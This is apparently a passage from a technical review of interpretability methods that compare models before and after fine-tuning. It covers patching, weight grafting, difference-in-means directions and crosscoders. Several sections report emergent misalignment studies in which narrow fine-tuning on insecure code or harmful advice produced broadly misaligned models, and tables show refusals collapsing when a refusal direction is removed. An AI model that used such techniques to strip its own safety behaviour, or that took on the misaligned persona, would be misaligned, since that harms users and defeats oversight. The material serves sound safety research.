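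The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and six kinds of instruction, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For the capital-letters instruction, copying activations mainly picked out attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly picked out neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists.

In follow-up tests on the same instruction, disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons feed into the top 20 heads, and many were ones that weight patching had identified. They conclude that early neurons probably hold much of what training changed, and that the middle-layer heads combine and pass on the result.

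The researchers call these neurons candidates, which is reasonable because the method can miss changes that only work together. If training changed a neuron to write in a new direction and an attention head to read from that direction, copying the weights of either one alone would do nothing. The score also depends on the chosen direction, and the researchers studied only six instructions because the directions for the others were too weak.

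Testing neurons individually is slow too. An exact search of the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours, compared with 6 seconds for a gradient approximation like attribution patching. The two methods agreed on 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, but on only 49 per cent in a 13-billion-parameter model.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swapped weights at selected token positions, so they could also test when the model uses what it learned. They fine-tuned four small models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The model processed each token separately, using fine-tuned weights at some positions and base weights at others. Later tokens attended to the cached keys and values from earlier ones.

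Using all the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned models, while using them at every other position left accuracy near zero. Nief and colleagues identify two routes, enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds the new fact to its representation of the actor as it processes the name. In recall, it retrieves the fact at the last token, just before answering. For some models and prompts, one route was enough on its own.

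Grafting overlaps with KV-cache patching. Using the fine-tuned weights for every token up to some point and the base weights afterwards is the same as giving the base model the fine-tuned cache up to that point. Grafting can also swap weights at a position in the middle of the text, or swap only some of the weights there. Nief and colleagues argue that grafting is less destructive than copying residual-stream activations, which overwrites what earlier layers wrote and so can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on.

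To study recall more closely, the researchers needed a model that had learned the format of the task but not the facts. Models that learn a relation in one direction often fail to answer in the other, so they trained one model only on sentences in which one actor always came first, and another on both orders. At the last token, they combined the MLPs and attention output matrices from the second model with the other attention weights from the first. In Gemma and Llama, these output matrices and the MLPs in the final layers supplied most of what the model needed to recall the fact, provided the other attention weights had already learned the task.

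The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and each route looked weaker under a stricter rule. Mixing the weights sometimes made common words such as "the" most likely instead. Fine-tuning Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films gave a similar result. The routes through the first actor's name and the last token together recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, although each was weaker on its own than with the invented facts.

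## Comparing directions and activations before and after fine-tuning

Patching between two versions of a model transfers whole activations. To find out how fine-tuning changed the representation of one concept, such as truth or harm, researchers can compute a direction for it in each version. They then measure the angle between the two directions and test whether the direction from one version still works in the other. If they don't know which concept to look for, they can run both versions on the same text and examine the average difference between their activations.

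### What a low cosine can mean

If fine-tuning rotates a direction, the cosine similarity between its old and new versions falls below 1. The mechanism may still be the same, so a low value alone does not show that the model has learned a new one.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of an activation is above 3, and the second entry has no effect. Harmless requests give (0, 0) before and after fine-tuning. Harmful requests give (2, 6) in the base model, which answers them, and (4, 0) in the fine-tuned model, which refuses. Difference-in-means finds the directions (2, 6) and (4, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Fine-tuning increased the first entry for harmful requests and removed an irrelevant difference in the second, but did not change the rule for refusing.

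Transfer tests can mislead in the same way. Adding the fine-tuned direction, (4, 0), to a harmless request makes both models refuse, while adding the base direction, (2, 6), makes neither refuse. Removing the fine-tuned direction from the fine-tuned model's (4, 0) leaves (0, 0), and the model stops refusing. Removing the base direction leaves (3.6, −1.2), and the model still refuses. Only the fine-tuned direction transfers to the other model, even though both models use the same mechanism. Adding twice the base direction, (4, 12), would reveal the shared mechanism because it makes both models refuse.

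Different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along distinct refusal directions always produced refusals, though in different styles.

The cosine between the directions from before and after fine-tuning can also be low because the researchers computed them from too few prompts or at different token positions, or because fine-tuning rotated the whole residual stream. A cosine near 1 doesn't show that later layers still use the direction as they did before fine-tuning.

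### Where models carry facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with two kinds of fine-tuned model. The SFT models had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, while the instruct models had been through every stage of their developers' training. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To find where each model represents facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched the residual stream from the true statement into the run on the false one, at one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They averaged the results over many pairs to map which layers and positions influenced each model's answer.

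The maps were very similar. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the maps for Llama's base and instruct models ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and between those for its base and SFT models from 0.979 to 0.998. One dataset contained facts from the SFT training data, and its correlations were 0.997 and 0.998. Mistral's results were similar, except for a correlation of −0.08 on a dataset where its SFT model tended to answer "TRUE" even to false statements.

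These correlations are high partly because most places matter in neither model, and the researchers set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. Suppose two maps have 100 entries each, and the same 90 are zero in both. Of the other ten, the first map has 1 in five places and 0.5 in the rest, and the second has these values swapped. The maps rank the ten places in opposite orders, but their correlation is 0.78. In the real maps for Llama's base and instruct models, the same few token positions mattered in both, but not always equally. The largest difference at any one place was between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

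Du and colleagues describe the maps as showing where models store knowledge. But editing experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that patching is better evidence of where activations carry a fact during a run than of which weights store it.

The researchers then patched between models. Activations from the base model almost always restored the answer in the fine-tuned model, but activations from the fine-tuned model often failed to do so in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones. In the box task that Prakash and colleagues studied, activations from fine-tuned models did work in the base model, so this failure does not always occur.

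### A truthfulness direction that transfers

Du and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for truthfulness from true and false statements, and tested it on kinds of statements they had not used to compute it. The directions from the base, SFT and instruct models had high cosine similarities, and the base model's direction worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own.

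The table shows this for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The probe columns give the percentage of statements that the direction classified correctly. A steering score of 1 would mean that adding or subtracting the direction made the model certain of the opposite answer.

| Statements about | Probe, own direction | Probe, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
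| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In Mistral, swapping the directions changed the steering scores by at most 0.02. The steering results are stronger evidence than probe transfer, because a probe could transfer even if later layers had stopped using the direction.

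The team also looked for why fine-tuning changes how confident models are. Some neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, affect confidence by changing the divisor in the final layer normalisation, with little effect on which token ranks highest. The researchers listed ten such neurons for each model and found that the base and fine-tuned lists shared eight to ten, with nearly the same properties. These neurons therefore don't explain the change in confidence.

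### A refusal direction that mostly does not

Refusal gave a different result. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and instruct models. Du and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counted answers that began with a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage refused, with each fine-tuned model's own direction next to the one from its base model:

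| Fine-tuned model | Requests and edit | No edit | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Harmful, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | Harmful, direction removed | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful, direction removed | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmful, direction removed | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Harmless, direction added | 0 | 100 | 8 |
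| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | Harmless, direction added | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless, direction added | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmless, direction added | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The researchers conclude that the direction changed and transfers poorly from base to fine-tuned models. The results for Llama Instruct and Gemma fit this conclusion, but two other results do not. Removing the base direction from Qwen lowered refusals almost as much as removing Qwen's own direction. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model caused refusals 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent in the base model. The researchers noticed this second exception and suggest that the SFT model may be easier to push into refusing.

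Part of the low cosine in Llama may come from the method. For each model, the researchers chose the token position that gave the most effective direction, and this position was different in all three versions. The base model also received a simpler prompt template than the others.

For transfer from fine-tuned to base models, Du and colleagues rely on earlier work that included the same Qwen and Gemma models. In that work, base models already refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction from either version raised the base models' refusal rate above 88 per cent. Removing the chat model's direction greatly reduced refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but made little difference in LLaMA 1 7B, an older model whose training text predates ChatGPT. The newer base models may therefore have learned to refuse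 from chatbot answers in their training text.

That earlier work concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, which seems to conflict with the claim that training changed the direction. The toy example shows how both could be true. If training strengthens a weak signal and removes unrelated differences, the direction rotates and transfers only from the fine-tuned model to the base model. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so we can't tell from their results whether a longer base vector would have worked.

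### What the average difference contains

A researcher can only compute these directions after deciding which concept to study. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to discover what a model had been trained on without seeing the training data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

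1. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text. At a middle layer, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then average the differences for each position.
2. They translate each average into words. To do this, they insert a multiple of it at the end of a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself, so the model tends to output words that match the vector.
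3. They add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent.

The averages clearly reflected the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning and the first few tokens of a text give a model little context. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. Another had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

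The team studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a preference for cats, or a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model. Steered text also resembled the training data much more than unsteered text did.

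The researchers then gave these results to an investigator, a GPT-5 agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model, which knew the answer, graded each report from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers from the models. Each question in the table is one prompt sent to both versions of a model:

| What the investigator had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
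|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a fairly low standard, because for the harmful-advice models the agent could earn it by naming the topic or noticing that the advice was bad. The differences alone reliably revealed harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of those six models.

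### Whether the traces are artificial

Every document in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training data. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions on ordinary web text, as we would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. In Gemma, predictions on web text became slightly worse, but replacing the component along control vectors had a similar effect.

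Each control vector was the difference between two of the original model's activations. This is a stricter control than a random vector, which may lie mostly in dimensions that don't affect later layers.

Mixing other text into the training data removed most of the trace. The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents, and adding 4,000 samples of web text made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. But the mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

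Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The 91 per cent success rate therefore applies to narrow, uniform training sets, and is little evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chat model trained on many kinds of data. Other research on narrowly trained models calls for similar caution, because these models may be unusually easy to interpret.

An average also hides changes that appear only in certain contexts. If fine-tuning adds (0, 5) to the activation on one text in a thousand and changes nothing on the rest, the average difference is (0, 0.005).

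### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can find such occasional changes because it breaks each activation into separate concepts. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input x, it computes a strength f_j(x) for every concept j, with only a few concepts active at a time. It then uses the same strengths to rebuild the activations of both models:

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

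h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat.

Each concept j has one direction in the base model, d_j,base, and another in the chat model, d_j,chat. The terms b_base and b_chat are constants. If the base direction has zero length and the chat direction doesn't, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers hoped that listing these "chat-only" concepts would help them find what chat training had added.

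*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many apparently chat-only concepts are products of the training loss. The standard crosscoder's loss keeps few concepts active by including a penalty proportional to f_j(x) times the combined length of the two directions. This penalty can create false chat-only concepts in two ways.

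The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on some input and contributes 1 to the chat model's activation but only 0.1 to the base model's. If the base direction has length w, the crosscoder minimises (0.1 − w)² + 0.3w, where 0.3 is the weight of the penalty on length. The minimum is at w = 0, so the crosscoder misses the concept in the base model. For the chat model, it minimises (1 − w)² + 0.3w, which gives w = 0.85, so it keeps the concept there.

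The other is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept as two separate concepts, one base-only and one chat-only. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is 2 whether the crosscoder splits the concept this way or represents it once with a direction in each model, so the loss does not favour the shared description. The researchers found pairs of this kind whose directions in the two models were identical.

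Shrinkage and decoupling can both make a crosscoder label a concept as chat-only when the base model also represents it. To detect these errors, researchers calculate what multiple of the concept's direction best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Calculating the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

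In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only concepts, and most failed this check. The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest concepts in each batch instead of penalising length. Representing a shared concept twice takes up two of those places, so training discourages this, and most of the chat-only concepts this crosscoder found passed the check.

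Minder and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affect behaviour. They added the concepts to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding the crosscoder's full set of concepts reduced the divergence by 78 per cent on the first few tokens of an answer and by 59 per cent over whole answers. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected concepts ranked as most chat-specific reduced the divergence on the first few tokens by 50 per cent, and the other half by only 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the concepts that reduced the divergence most.

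Some of the chat-only concepts were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked about the model's own feelings, and several others when there were different reasons to refuse. About 40 per cent of the chat-only concepts were active mainly on the fixed tokens of the chat template. Copying the chat model's activations at only those tokens brought the output at least as close to the chat model's output as adding the half of the concepts most specific to chat did. Loos and Eberle also found large effects at template tokens in their cache experiments.

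Even the improved crosscoder does not show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when an existing one is active. It also misses much of the difference between the models, since over whole answers the part it did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

### Emergent misalignment and shared directions

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test whether different kinds of training change the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course,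 most of the effect disappeared.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-means to compute a misalignment direction in several such models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models had converged on a common representation of misalignment.

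Li and colleagues argue that the directions agree because the datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the model gives it. They tested this by rewriting some datasets as programming tasks with the same content. The table shows the average cosine similarity across layers for two 32-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
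| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

As with refusal, low cosines alone don't prove that the mechanisms differ, so the researchers also tested one model's direction on another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. This is good evidence that one model's direction can't always repair another model. The test doesn't explain the rise, which may come partly from setting the component to zero, since zero isn't always a neutral value.

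Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components shared by misaligned models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice and computed a misalignment direction for each. They then patched one attention head at a time from each copy into the original model and ranked the heads by how far they moved the residual stream towards that copy's direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the three lists had been drawn at random from the 368 heads, the chance of even one head appearing in all of them would be less than 1 in 1,000.

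To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they gave each copy's top five heads their original outputs while the model wrote its answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No edit | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

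The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing their outputs with those from another copy recovered 59 to 119 per cent of their original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred. But the behavioural test used only nine prompts, and the objection about format remains because all three datasets consist of advice.

Nadaf offers a possible way to reconcile these findings. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model process the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. From the differences he computed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. Two models could use perpendicular directions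 within a shared subspace, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in the same plane. Nobody has shown that this explains the low cosines for code.

When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, removing the subspace during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so the experiment doesn't show that the subspace specifically causes misalignment to spread.

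### Persona vectors and prediction

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work on training methods, explains that the procedure for finding them needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To find a vector for evil, for example, researchers apply difference-in-means to runs with system prompts that call for evil behaviour and runs with prompts that call for kind behaviour. They can then use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors, and proposed that this explains emergent misalignment.

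Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona, because the misalignment depends on how close a prompt is to the training data. They measured closeness in the base model by comparing each prompt's activation with the average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 for the base models' answers.

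Before training the model, the researchers could therefore predict from the training data which prompts would bring out misalignment. They grouped the prompts in bins of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best, so the prediction is probably less accurate for a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that behaviours spread more narrowly when the system prompt used in training was further from the default.

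If misalignment were a change of persona, prompting a model to be evil should produce a similar pattern to fine-tuning. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for models with an evil system prompt. However, the correlation for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo, which was as strong as after fine-tuning, to 0.69 in Gemma. The comparison is therefore evidence against a single persona account for three of the four models, but not for Olmo.

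Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt, such as rewording it or adding random tokens at the end. Misalignment directions like those Soligo and colleagues computed gave inconsistent predictions, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. Li and colleagues did better by fitting a new direction in the base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's scores, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. That method requires the fine-tuned model's answers, so researchers can't use it to screen a dataset before training.
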